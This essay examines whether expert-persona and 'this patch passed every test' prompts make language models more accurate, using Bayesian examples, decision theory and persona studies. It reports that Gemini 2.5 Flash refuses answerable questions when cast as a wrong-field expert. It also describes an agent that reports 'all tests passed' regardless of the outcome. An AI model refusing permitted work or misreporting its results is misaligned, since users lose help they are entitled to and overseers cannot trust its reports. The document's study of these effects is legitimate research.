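The account includes a test of whether praise will work. According to Nardo, flattering a character improves the answers if and only if characters who receive that flattery on the actual internet are more likely to answer correctly. The effect of a label therefore depends on how people have used it, rather than on whether it would be a good sign in an ideal world.

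The archive of 1,000 answers shows how much can depend on this. Experts wrote 200 of them and are right 90% of the time, novices wrote 800 and are right 30% of the time, and overall accuracy is 42%. Suppose now that some of the texts call their author an expert. The label changes the odds that an expert is writing by Bayes' rule:

P(expert | label) / P(novice | label) = P(expert) / P(novice) × P(label | expert) / P(label | novice)

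Experts wrote 200 of the answers and novices wrote 800, so the odds that an expert wrote a given answer are 1 to 4. If the label appears on 80% of experts' answers and 40% of novices' answers, the odds for a labelled answer double to 1 to 2. Experts wrote 160 of the labelled answers and got 144 right, while novices wrote 320 and got 96 right, so 240 of the 480 labelled answers, or 50%, are right. A base model that has learned both ways of working, and treats the prompt as one more labelled text, would improve from 42% to 50% correct.

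Real experts may have less need to say they are experts. If only 20% of their texts carry the label and novices use it as before, 40 labelled answers come from experts and 320 from novices. Of these 360, 132 are right, so accuracy falls to 37%.

| Experts' texts with the label | Novices' texts with the label | Experts among labelled authors | Accuracy after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 83% | 80% |
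| 80% | 40% | 33% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 20% | 42% |
| 20% | 40% | 11% | 37% |

Only the ratio between the first two columns matters. To raise accuracy to 80%, experts would have to use the label 20 times as often as novices. Few boasts are that reliable, though a hard-to-fake detail, such as a byline in a specialist journal, might come closer.

Reynolds and McDonell give an example in which the label "expert" tracked something other than expertise. They had GPT-3 complete a story about an "Expert Generator", a machine that finds the person, real or fictional, best qualified to answer any question. The question was what humankind should do to ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. GPT-3 wrote that the machine chose Elon Musk and that the narrator was surprised, having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. In GPT-3's training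 text, the name most closely tied to expertise on a subject may simply be the most famous one.

Nardo's test also applies to statements that an answer is correct. In the archive, right answers are three times as common among experts as among novices, so knowing that an answer is right triples the odds that an expert wrote it. This is why that fact raised the expert share to 43%, more than the label did in the more favourable of the two cases above. But a prompt can supply only the words "This answer is correct", not the fact, and people put such words in front of wrong answers too. If they do so as often as with right answers, the words don't change the odds that the author is an expert.

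On this account, one wrong answer is also stronger evidence against an expert author than one right answer is for one. The label doubles the odds that the author is an expert rather than a novice, bringing them to 1 to 2. One right answer in the text then triples those odds and raises the expected accuracy of the next answer to 66%. One wrong answer instead divides them by seven, since experts are wrong 10% of the time and novices 70%, and expected accuracy drops to 34%, lower than with no label or earlier answer. An expert persona at the start of a long session should therefore have less effect as the model's mistakes accumulate. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy dropped after a faulty record, which fits this pattern, though they used no personas.

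### Praise that belongs to fiction

Some praise may help, but too much can make correct answers less likely. Nardo gives a typical example of the excessive praise users have tried, in which a character called Jane is perfectly honest and has an IQ of 9,000 and a computer of unlimited power. Nobody describes a real person this way, so a reader would infer that the text is fiction, and probably bad fiction, in which clever characters make foolish mistakes whenever the plot needs them to. Jane is therefore more likely than a modestly described character to invent a gadget, but less likely to give a correct blueprint for one.

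Suppose that three quarters of the texts that call somebody "smart" are factual, with 80% of their answers right, and the rest are fiction, with 40% right. A model that conditions on the word would be right 70% of the time. Now suppose that only one in twenty texts that give somebody an IQ of 9,000 is factual, and that 95% of the answers in those factual texts are right. Accuracy is then 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 40%, or about 43%. The more extreme praise describes better authors when it is true, but it is so rarely true that the model almost always simulates a fictional character.

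Adding that the story is completely true doesn't solve this, because that sentence is also part of the text. Nardo compares it to a book's blurb, which readers normally take as a reliable statement from outside the book, but nothing in a prompt is outside the text in that way. If the description of Jane is absurd enough, the assurance that it is true is further evidence that the narrator is unreliable.

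It is also doubtful whether a prompt can select an author who has never existed. *Meta Programming GPT*, a forum post from before GPT-4, imagines giving a model the sentence "I asked the superintelligence how to cure cancer" and having it write the reply. The model might work out what a superintelligence really would say, or it might write what people imagine one would say, which is probably something vague about genetic engineering. Human writing contains many of these imagined replies but none from a real superintelligence.

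### The likeliest way for a description to be true

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examined these limits carefully in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They wanted to know how people might safely get useful research out of a very strong predictive model by describing situations in which good research would appear. They think of such a model as predicting what a camera will show. A user can tell the model what the camera saw, but can't change the facts that produced the image. The camera could show a diamond in a vault because someone put a picture of one in front of the lens. In a success prompt, the text is the camera's view. The user can write a sentence reporting that the tests passed, but has to hope that good code is the best explanation for it.

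Telling a model that the work succeeded could select a capable author, because success is evidence about who did the work. Hubinger and colleagues point out that information about a later time also bears on an earlier one. For example, if we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday. Similarly, if a patch passed a hard test suite, a competent programmer was probably writing it from the first line.

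But a success has many possible explanations, and a predictor weights them by their probability. Jozdien (2022) writes in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* that conditions sort outcomes "based on likelihood, not optimality". Asked for a scene with a lot of paperclips, a base model describes somebody buying them in a shop. Jozdien also borrows a scene from a Harry Potter fan novel in which a character tries to use time travel to solve a problem. The character resolves to act so that the only consistent history is one where a note from the future contains the answer. The note instead reads "Do not mess with time", which is just as consistent and much simpler to bring about.

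Hubinger and colleagues tried a mild version on a post-trained model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. When they gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it began by saying that unfortunately no single solution exists. That is a realistic continuation, since an article with that title probably wouldn't contain a solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, after a research group that works on alignment, the model wrote an introduction announcing that the report presented a full solution and outlining what it would cover. They say they can't tell whether this was the model's best attempt or only a text that claims to succeed. The passage they print contains no solution, only the announcement and outline, so on its face it looks more like a sign of success than like the work of a better researcher.

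The more impressive the success a prompt describes, the more likely it is that the text has an unusual explanation, such as a joke. A user might seriously want information from a model when prompting it with "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", but a predictor may continue the text as an April Fools' post because the title would suit one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding details that a joke would lack, such as reviews from reliable outlets and a date other than 1 April. If developers had trained the model on text marked with its web address and date, a user could also specify where and when the piece appeared. This is similar to the hard-to-fake byline in the label calculation, and it takes far more work than writing "You are a world-class expert".

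A predictor may also correctly infer that somebody is writing a prompt. If a described event is improbable enough, the likelier explanation may be that a person made it up to steer a language model, and the predictor could then continue by writing more of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues expected AI companies to deal with this problem for commercial reasons, and a current assistant does normally answer a prompt instead of extending it. The tendency remains outside the chat format, however. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it wrote the closing lines of a data file, as though the request had been one of the file's entries.

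Very good work may even suggest an author who isn't human. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues worried about this mainly for safety reasons, because a description of superhuman research might lead a model to predict the output of a malicious AI. For someone who only wants a bug fixed, a machine author could be an improvement. In either case, the description alone doesn't determine which kind of author the model imitates.

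### Asking for the answer too soon

Even if a prompt selects an expert author, the model still needs space to work out the solution. A human expert does this before publishing, with scratch work and false starts that the published version leaves out. A model that imitates the published version has to produce the solution in the order an article presents it, which is seldom the order in which anyone could find it. Proponents of the simulator account have raised this objection to their own method since 2022. They recommend describing a process that searches for the truth rather than a text that already contains it, and warn that an early attempt at the answer can turn everything after it into rationalisation.

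Reynolds and McDonell gave the same warning about GPT-3, and one of their printed samples happens to illustrate it. The problem was to find f(f(3)), where f(x) is x times x. The correct answer is 81. They added "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" to the prompt. GPT-3 wrote that the answer was 27. On the next line it correctly calculated that f(3) is 9, but again gave 27 as the answer.

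This counts against success prompts that call for the answer first. On a hard problem, "Here is the correct answer:" puts the answer before the working that an expert would rely on, while "What follows is the notebook of a careful mathematician" leaves room for that working. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which avoids much of this problem, but a prompt that states the answer and calls it correct can still bring it back.

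### Assistants that already play an expert

Most of this reasoning is about base models, which Shanahan and colleagues explicitly make their focus. The fullest recent restatement for assistants is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. They treat post-training as further evidence about the character the model simulates, which they call the Assistant. When developers train on a helpful and accurate reply, characters who would write that reply become more probable. The prompt adds more evidence, so an expert persona could still shift the Assistant somewhat.

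Some evidence suggests that selecting a character changes the content of a model's answers as well as their manner. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to state that the United States has 38 states. Nobody had taught it that number, but it fits the sort of nineteenth-century author who would use those names. A 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Changing those patterns changed the behaviour, and both prompts and training could shift them. Making things up less often is part of being accurate, but neither experiment tested whether a claim of expertise makes a model more expert.

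Marks and colleagues also describe an ability that models have but often don't use, which the simulator account depends on. Base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because it isn't always the most probable continuation. A common view among developers is that post-training mainly draws this ability out. The evidence for that view is mixed. In one study the paper cites, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text, but in another, small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Marks and colleagues think that treating all post-training as conditioning goes somewhat too far, and they expect the view that it merely elicits existing abilities to become less accurate as companies do more of it.

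A success prompt has less effect, however, if post-training has already selected a capable author. In their shorter summary, Marks and colleagues say that post-training establishes the Assistant as especially knowledgeable and helpful. Suppose that in the running example it has raised the share of expert authors from 20% to 95%, which gives an accuracy of 87%. The label that doubles the odds of an expert author now raises accuracy only to 88%, whereas it raised the base model's accuracy by eight points. A label that halves the odds lowers accuracy to 84%, so a good assistant loses more accuracy from the wrong persona than it gains from the right one. An expert persona might also make the model worse at questions outside the expert's field. Developers have trained the Assistant to answer questions on nearly everything, but a human physicist knows physics, and a model that imitated one closely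 might do worse on a question about contract law.

A simulated author also can't be more capable than the model that simulates it. Marks and colleagues use the example of a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. A different character would help only in the first case. When an assistant miscounts the letters in a word, they suspect that the underlying model can't count them. If so, a persona with a doctorate in linguistics would miscount them too. Enthusiasts spent the summer of 2023 trying to prompt the base version of GPT-4 into forecasting stock prices. None of their prompts worked, most likely because the model contained no accurate forecaster for them to select.

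### How to tell selection from news management

Experiments can check these conditions. Researchers can look for unused ability by asking a model the same question many times. If some of a hundred answers are right, there may be a better author to select, and a good label should make right answers more frequent. No label should produce a right answer that never appears in these tries. The questions have to be hard to guess, since a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. Labels should also help base models more than post-trained ones, and help more where a plain question leaves the task or the expected standard unclear.

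Accuracy should also depend on the strength of the praise, rising with a believable description and falling again once the description becomes absurd. If the prompt affected only manner, stronger praise could keep making the answers sound grander even past that point. The same words should help in one field and do nothing, or harm, in another, because how well labels have tracked quality varies between fields.

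Both positions predict a more confident tone, so tone alone can't show which is right. In the archive, the label that raises accuracy from 42% to 50% raises the share of confident answers by the same amount. The test is whether confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. If the label selects experts, 66% of confident answers are still right, against 34% of hesitant ones, whereas if the model lacks the knowledge and copies only the manner, both kinds are right equally often.

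The account's easiest prediction to test is that a prompt describing a poor author should make the answers worse. This should happen even in the strongest assistants, because a model doesn't need unused ability to give worse answers.

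## The case that news management is the wrong description

The phrase "managing the news" implies that someone chooses an act because it is a good sign. On the third position, neither the person who writes a success prompt nor the model fits that description well. The writer is usually trying to cause a good result, and the model doesn't choose in the way that evidential decision theory describes.

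### Who would be managing the news

When a person types "This patch passed every test" before the model writes the patch, the sentence is one of the causes of what the model writes. Suppose a team gives an agent 400 bugs and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include the sentence in the prompt. The patches work 60% of the time with the sentence and 50% of the time without it. Because the coin assigned the bugs, any hidden difference between the two groups is due to chance, so the ten-point gap is an estimate of the sentence's effect. A causal decision theorist would keep typing the sentence even though it is false at the time, because its falsity doesn't change the calculation. Similarly, a coach who tells a nervous team that the match is as good as won may help them win it.

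A team that looked only at its old records could wrongly conclude that long personas improve results. Engineers who write long personas may also describe the bug more carefully, and the description may be what helps. A newcomer who copies the persona but leaves out the description has copied a sign of good prompting without its cause. Still, the newcomer is mistaken about causes, while Lewis criticized people who know that an act won't help and choose it anyway because it would be good news.

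His complaint fits someone who is satisfied with the report, like the manager whose agent ends every job with "all tests passed". But an engineer who runs the tests and keeps a success prompt only if more patches pass is choosing the prompt for its effects.

On the simulator account, the text also has a simulated author, who may reason about causes. If the model simulates a programmer who adds a test for empty input because the last fix failed on such input, that programmer has a causal reason for adding the test.

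The model assigns probabilities to tokens, and software draws one. An agent that picked acts for their news value would behave differently from a model that samples them. We could say that the model manages the news only in a loose sense, meaning that its output shifts towards signs of success as if someone had picked them for that reason.

### Sampling and maximising

Suppose programmers respond to a certain kind of bug with either a quick patch or a full rewrite. They make the quick patch nine times in ten, and it passes the tests 30% of the time. The rewrite passes 90% of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 27 quick patches and 9 rewrites pass, so a base model conditioned on success makes the quick patch 27 times out of 36.

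| Repair | Share of all attempts | Passes the tests | Share after conditioning on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Rewrite | 10% | 90% | 25% |

An evidential decision theorist would compare 0.9 with 0.3 and choose the rewrite every time. If nothing hidden affects both the choice of repair and the result, a causal decision theorist would do the same. The conditioned model chooses the quick patch, the option with the worse news, three times out of four. It succeeds 45% of the time, which is better than the programmers' 36% but half of what either theorist would achieve. Setting the software to take the most probable option instead of drawing at random wouldn't help, because that option is still the quick patch.

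Repeated training brings the model closer to the theories. If developers retrain it on its own successful attempts, each round triples the odds of a rewrite, because rewrites succeed three times as often. The odds start at 1:9, then rise to 1:3, 1:1 and 3:1. In *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) analyse this process for tasks with many steps. They show that when each action has a fixed consequence, the retraining is equivalent to lowering a "temperature", a number that sets how loosely the model's choices follow the expected results. As the temperature approaches zero, the sampler becomes a maximiser.

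Conditioning also judges each act by what the people in the records went on to do, as in the card game of Douglas and colleagues. An example from Karwowski and Douglas shows that this can harm a maximiser more than a sampler. A runner can take a fast ridge path or a slow forest path. The ridge path forks, with one branch leading to the finish and the other into a chasm. The forest path also forks, and both branches reach the finish, but so late that the runner gets the prize only three times in four. The runners in the records chose at random at every fork, so half of those on the ridge won the prize.

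A model conditioned on winning weights the ridge by 1/2 and the forest by 3/4, so it takes the ridge 40% of the time. Once on the ridge it always takes the safe branch, because nobody who won went into the chasm. Its chance of winning the prize is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%. An evidential agent that chose its first path by news value in the same records would always take the forest and win 75% of the time. The conditioned model does better than this agent, but a runner who knew they would choose correctly at the second fork would take the ridge and always win.

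In a forum comment, Douglas says that goal-conditioned models of this kind have no utility function, that their beliefs don't change, and that we can't always get from them the probability that they will reach the goal. Douglas also says that they don't reliably pick the action most likely to lead to the result they are conditioned on, and that people often do something similar, asking what someone would do in their situation rather than what would work best.

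The forum post *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions about how to reach an outcome from behaviour selected because it reaches the outcome. Conditioning on success is closer to selection, which supports the view that "news management" is the wrong term, since selection doesn't require an agent that prefers good news. But the practical worry remains, because selection can preserve useless behaviour along with useful behaviour that nobody understands, the kind Douglas observes in traditional ways of preparing food. Just as a recipe may keep a pointless step along with the one that removes a poison, conditioning may keep a confident comment along with the line of code that fixes the bug.

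### An agent built to choose by news value

Developers can also build a language-model agent that does choose by news value. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, describes how. Developers train a model on records of an agent's actions, the states of the world that followed and the rewards, including the total reward still to come. At each turn, the model predicts the total reward after each possible action. The software takes the action with the highest predicted total and adds it to the text. The post calls the result an evidential decision theorist, because each prediction is an ordinary conditional expectation. It also links hallucination, the tendency of language models to state made-up facts, to the known trouble that such agents have with causality.

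A success prompt skips the comparison between actions that would justify the name "news management". The same post describes a faster method in which the user specifies a high reward and the model produces an action to match. This method performs somewhat worse and can confuse the model when the reward is out of reach. The prompt "This patch passed every test" works like the faster method. A current agent may still compare several repairs in its written reasoning, but it can do that by working out what each repair would change, with or without a success prompt.

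In a reply to the post, a commenter agrees that an agent that maximises predicted reward looks evidential, but thinks the more important issue is where the predictions come from. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and wrongly predicts that taking the ten will leave it with nothing. It takes the five, so it never tests the false prediction. The standard solution is to have the agent choose partly at random while it learns. The commenter notes that agents trained this way tend to behave like causal decision theorists in Newcomb problems. A plausible reason is that a random choice is uncorrelated with what is already in the boxes, so the agent learns only how much each act itself adds to the reward.

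The commenter attributes the self-delusion in Ortega and colleagues' box game to a change of distribution, since the model learned from agents who had seen a hidden fact and now has to predict results for an agent who hasn't. The commenter compares this to someone who learns that sick people go to the doctor and healthy people don't, then avoids the doctor to have evidence of being healthy.

Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose 20 people in 100 are ill. Of these, 18 go to the doctor and 2 stay at home. Of the 80 healthy people, 8 go and 72 stay at home. Only 2 of the 74 people who stay at home are ill, or 2.7%. But someone who decides to stay at home without considering how they feel still has a 20% chance of being ill. The 2.7% applies to people who stayed at home because they felt well.

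In symbols, let a be the act, S success and X the hidden fact. The records give

P(S | a) = Σ P(X | a) × P(S | a and X)

while an agent that acts without seeing X should use

P′(S | a) = Σ P(X) × P(S | a and X)

with both sums running over X. Ortega and colleagues obtain the second formula by treating the act as an intervention. The commenter obtains it from the assumption that the new agent's act is independent of X and everything else is unchanged, and argues that causal reasoning isn't needed. An evidential decision theorist who knows about the change can use the second formula and reach the right answer.

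This approach lets us redescribe the problem with success prompts. In the invented archive of experts and novices, confidence had news value but no efficacy. If a model's predictions take into account that it wrote an answer itself, without the experts' information, confidence has no news value either. Douglas and colleagues diagnose the padlock problem similarly. They say we want the agent to find the action that is evidence about the outcome, but it finds the action that is evidence about a hidden state, which is in turn evidence about the outcome. On this view, the model's mistake is that it uses news about someone else, not that it seeks good news.

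The commenter wasn't convinced that the same mechanism explains hallucination and wanted more evidence. In a later experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma did the reverse of what the theory predicts, which supports that caution.

### The tickle defence

Someone who stays away from the doctor can usually notice how they feel, and that tells them more about their health than staying at home does. The commenter appeals to this idea, the tickle defence, to argue that evidential decision theory handles such cases correctly when people apply it properly. The philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed versions of the defence. In the smoking story, the gene makes people smoke by making them want to, and a person can notice the wanting, or "tickle", before deciding. Let T be the fact that the person feels it, and let p be the probability of cancer given T. If the gene affects smoking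 only through the tickle, then

P(cancer | smoke and T) = P(cancer | abstain and T) = p

With the values used earlier, the news value of smoking is −9p + (1 − p), or 1 − 10p, and that of abstaining is −10p. Because the person already has the bad news, smoking is one point ahead for every value of p, as in the causal calculation.

A more general version of the defence, often called the "metatickle" defence, doesn't require a physical craving. It assumes that an agent knows its own beliefs and desires, and that any hidden factor influences its choice only through them. Jeffrey also proposed revising his theory to take into account whether an act would still look best to someone who had already decided to do it. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* treats the metatickle argument as a defence of the original theory and Jeffrey's proposal as a conservative revision of it.

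Critics object that people don't always know their own motives, and that a hidden factor might influence a choice without their noticing. Some have used step-by-step models of deliberation to argue that the defence fails in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the defence works for some deliberative processes if we understand rational deliberation adequately, though he calls his proposal modest.

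We can apply the defence to the language model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of an unfamiliar paper. Suppose that people who name the author of such a paper are right 95% of the time, but the model is choosing blindly among five plausible names, so its guess is right 20% of the time. If the model can tell that it doesn't know, it already has the bad news, and seeing "Maxwell" on the page shouldn't change its estimate of the chance that the name is right. An instruction such as "Here is the correct answer:" shouldn't change it either, because the user doesn't know the author.

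However, to discount "Maxwell", the model has to combine the fact that it doesn't know the author with the fact that it wrote the name itself. The first fact isn't enough, because during its original training a base model read many names it couldn't have predicted, written by people who knew them. In those cases, its own ignorance was a good reason to trust the text. A chat format marks which turns are the assistant's own, but the assistant still has to use that information correctly.

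Kumaran and colleagues' experiment tests this step fairly directly. An agent that fully knew its own state would gain no confidence from seeing an answer it had just given, but Gemma became more confident. Gemma also treated another model's answers differently from its own, so confusion about whose answer it was reading doesn't explain the mistake.

The experiment with confidence ratings at each step of a solution suggests a different weakness. In the terms of the tickle defence, the models often failed to detect the tickle but could act on one that researchers pointed out. An accurate statement of the information the model lacks might therefore help more than a success prompt.

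So the tickle defence may succeed for an ideal evidential agent and still fail for an actual model. The model would then be failing to use information about itself, an error that evidential decision theory doesn't recommend, but the user would still have the same unjustified confidence.

### When imitating success improves performance

Developers often improve models by having them attempt a task many times and training them to imitate the successful attempts. Russo proves that, under certain conditions, this makes the models succeed more often, and calculates by how much. If this were merely news management, we would expect the models to pick up the signs of success without succeeding more often.

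The case of a single choice takes only a few lines. Let π(a) be the probability that the agent takes act a, and let Q(a) be the probability that this act succeeds. V now stands for the agent's overall success rate, which is the average of Q:

V = Σ π(a) × Q(a)

By Bayes' rule, the share of successful attempts that used act a is

π₊(a) = π(a) × Q(a) / V

An agent that imitates its successes takes each act with this new probability. Its success rate becomes

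Σ π₊(a) × Q(a) = Σ π(a) × Q(a)² / V

The sum of π(a) × Q(a)² is the average of Q², which equals V² plus the variance of Q. Dividing by V gives

new success rate = V + Var(Q) / V

A variance can't be negative, so the success rate can't fall. It stays the same only if every act the agent takes is equally likely to succeed.

The quick patch succeeds 30% of the time and the rewrite 90%, so V is 60% at the stage of training when the model chooses them equally often. Each value of Q is 0.3 from the average, so the variance is 0.09 and the gain is 0.09 / 0.6, or 15 percentage points. A direct calculation gives the same gain. The rewrite accounts for three quarters of the successes, and 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% is 75%, which is 15 points above V.

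The gain can also be tiny. Russo gives an example with two equally likely options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating successes raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, only 1% of the gain from always choosing the better option. For tasks with many steps, he proves that the relative improvement in the chance of success from any point is at least Var(Q) / V² at that point. He describes the method as conservative because it finds the best improvement, to a first approximation, among changes of limited size.

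The formula for π₊ also limits how much conditioning can favour a rare method. Since Q(a) can't exceed 1, the new probability of an act is at most π(a) / V. Suppose one attempt in a thousand uses a method that always works. If half of all attempts succeed, imitating the successful ones makes that method only twice as common. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the method becomes a hundred times as common and accounts for one attempt in ten. Conditioning on success therefore singles out a rare skill better when the task is hard, provided the success is real.

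This guarantee depends on several conditions, and a success prompt doesn't ensure any of them. One is that the record shows the agent's own behaviour, so that Q(a) measures how an act turns out when the agent itself makes the later choices. If other people made those choices, Q(a) measures how well the act worked for them, and they may have known things the agent doesn't, as the experts in the padlock experiment did.

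There must also be no confounder. In Russo's set-up, the agent sees the current state and then draws an act at random, so no hidden fact can influence both the act and the result. The archive of experts and novices doesn't meet this condition when tone is the act, because expertise affects both tone and accuracy. Confident answers are right 56% of the time and hesitant ones 32%, so the variance formula predicts that imitating the tone of right answers will raise accuracy from 42% to about 45%. But changing only the tone leaves accuracy at 42%, so the predicted gain is entirely due to confounding.

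If an agent learns from its own random choices and sees everything that influenced them, P(success | act) is also the probability that the act would cause success. The act that is the best news is then also the one most likely to cause success, so evidential and causal decision theorists would both choose it, and calling the procedure news management would be misleading.

The label "success" must be accurate as well. In training, developers can run the tests and keep only the patches that pass. A prompt contains only the words "passed every test". The effect of those words, like that of the label "expert", depends on how people have used them. Suppose the two repairs are again equally common, but programmers announce success after 50% of rewrites and 80% of quick patches, perhaps because people who work hastily also announce success hastily. Conditioning on the announcement then selects quick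 patches 62% of the time and lowers the true success rate from 60% to 53%. Russo gives a general formula for such substitute measures of success. A substitute can help more than the true measure if it distinguishes more sharply between acts, but it does harm if acts that score well on it tend to be worse at the real task.

A team could meet these conditions by having a model write many patches, running the tests on each, and retraining the model on the patches with "This patch passed every test" placed before only those that passed. Prompting the model with that sentence for bugs of the same kind would then condition it on its own real successes. Without that training, the sentence's effect depends on what it happened to accompany in other people's writing.

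## Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

To test an expert persona fairly, researchers have to give the same model the same questions with and without the persona. Few of the early studies that seemed to favour expert personas made this comparison. Later studies that did mostly found gains of about a point or no gain at all, along with some large losses.

### The first positive results

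*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz et al., 2023) tested two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Each prompt asked, "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" For high-school computer science, for example, the persona could be an expert in that subject, in another science, or in a distant field such as history. On average, both models were most accurate with the matching expert and least accurate with the distant one, in all four groups of subjects.

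The persona clearly affected the answers, but Salewski and colleagues had no run without a persona, so they couldn't tell whether the matching expert raised accuracy or the others lowered it. A model predicting what a historian would say about computer science may do worse than usual, which would make the computer scientist persona look good by comparison. The closest thing to a control was a set of neutral personas such as "student" and "average person". With GPT-3.5, these did about as well as experts from the same broad field, but not as well as the matching expert. Even this comparison may overstate the benefit of the expert persona, because "average person" describes a mediocre author.

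When a model scored close to chance, as Vicuna did in high-school macroeconomics, the ranking of the personas became less clear. The simulator account predicts this, since a model can't simulate an author whose knowledge it lacks, whatever label the prompt uses.

Personas made a larger difference when the models wrote text instead of choosing a lettered answer. Salewski and colleagues asked for 45-word descriptions of car models, removed the cars' names, and had an image-recognition program match photographs to the descriptions. The program identified about 4% of the cars from descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% from those it wrote as a 20-year-old. It identified cars about twice as often from a car mechanic's descriptions as from an ornithologist's, and the ornithologist had a similar lead for birds. The personas therefore changed what the descriptions contained as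 well as how they sounded, though again nobody compared them with descriptions written without a persona.

The other influential early result came from *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). For each request, GPT-3.5 first wrote a paragraph describing the ideal person to answer it, such as a physicist who specializes in atomic structure, and then answered as that person. GPT-4 judged 500 pairs of answers, preferring the expert's answer in 48.5% of them and the answer written without a persona in 23%.

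The judge rated overall quality and had no answer key, so this result doesn't directly measure accuracy, though people often cite it as evidence of accuracy. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and a longer answer can impress a judge without being more correct. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) measured accuracy in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* They hand-picked 750 reasoning questions, because many items in the usual tests contain errors, and gave them to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Expert prompts improved accuracy by only 1% on average, which could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

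### 162 roles without a winner

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested nine openly available models on 2,410 MMLU questions, with each of 162 roles and with no role as a control. Most roles were occupations, and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. None of the roles improved accuracy significantly over the control, and some reduced it. In two of the Qwen2.5 models, none of the roles had a measurable effect.

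Matching the occupation to the subject raised accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points compared with a mismatched occupation. Zheng and colleagues also compared "You are a lawyer" with "You are talking to a lawyer", and accuracy was slightly higher with the second prompt. This is some evidence against the idea that the sentence works by making the simulated author a lawyer, although people may well write more carefully for an expert reader.

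When Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the answers, accuracy rose substantially. This seems to show that the right role can make a model more accurate, but picking afterwards also rewards luck. Suppose that roles only changed the model's answers at random, and that each of the 162 roles had a 5% chance of producing the right answer to a hard question. If these chances were independent, at least one role would be right 99.98% of the time. Answers from one model are far from independent, so luck would contribute less than this, but it would still contribute. Zheng and colleagues then trained programs to choose the role in advance, and these did little better than a random choice.

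Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), however, found in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* that results varied more between 162 personas of their own than between 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". This held for all seven models and all five sets of questions. So a persona has an effect beyond that of rewording the prompt, but its effect on accuracy has little to do with how expert the persona is.

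### Graduate-level questions

The models in these tests are now old, and so is MMLU. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the Wharton business school, tested newer models on harder questions. The models included two of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The first set of questions, GPQA Diamond, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant field get 65% of these right, while skilled outsiders with web access get 34%. The second set has 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten options per question.

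The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, giving 4,950 answers per model and prompt on GPQA and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. The expert personas began "You are a world-class expert in" and named a field that matched the question, was related to it (mathematics for a physics question) or was unrelated (economics). Three other personas had little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

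On GPQA, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when its field matched the question's. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points (95% CI 2.9 to 16.4). None of the three positions predicts this gain, and Basil and colleagues treat it as a quirk of the model. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's accuracy, and the four-year-old persona also lowered GPT-4o's.

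On MMLU-Pro, expert personas gave no significant improvement in five of the six models, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, and it did better with all five of the expert personas it received. The engineering expert, for example, added 8.9 points, with an interval of 3.3 to 14.8. But all five comparisons used the same baseline, so one unusually low baseline would have produced all five gains. The later Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

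These intervals extend about six or seven points on either side of the estimate. Asking a question 25 times gives a good measure of how often the model gets that question right, but the intervals are still wide because there are only 198 or 300 questions. If the other comparisons were about as precise, an expert persona that added two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. Every run, including those without a persona, also began with GPQA's default line, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." The experiment therefore measured the effect of calling the model a world-class expert when it had already been called very intelligent. The results rule out the large, dependable improvement that the prompting guides seem to promise, but not a small one.

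When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in the wrong field, it also declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 tries at each question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. The simulator account would lead us to expect this, since an expert in economics might well say the same about a question on organic chemistry. But the model could answer many of these questions, so the persona was hiding its ability.

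*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (March 2026) reports a larger test with a similar result for accuracy. Every version of the expert persona lowered scores on MMLU.

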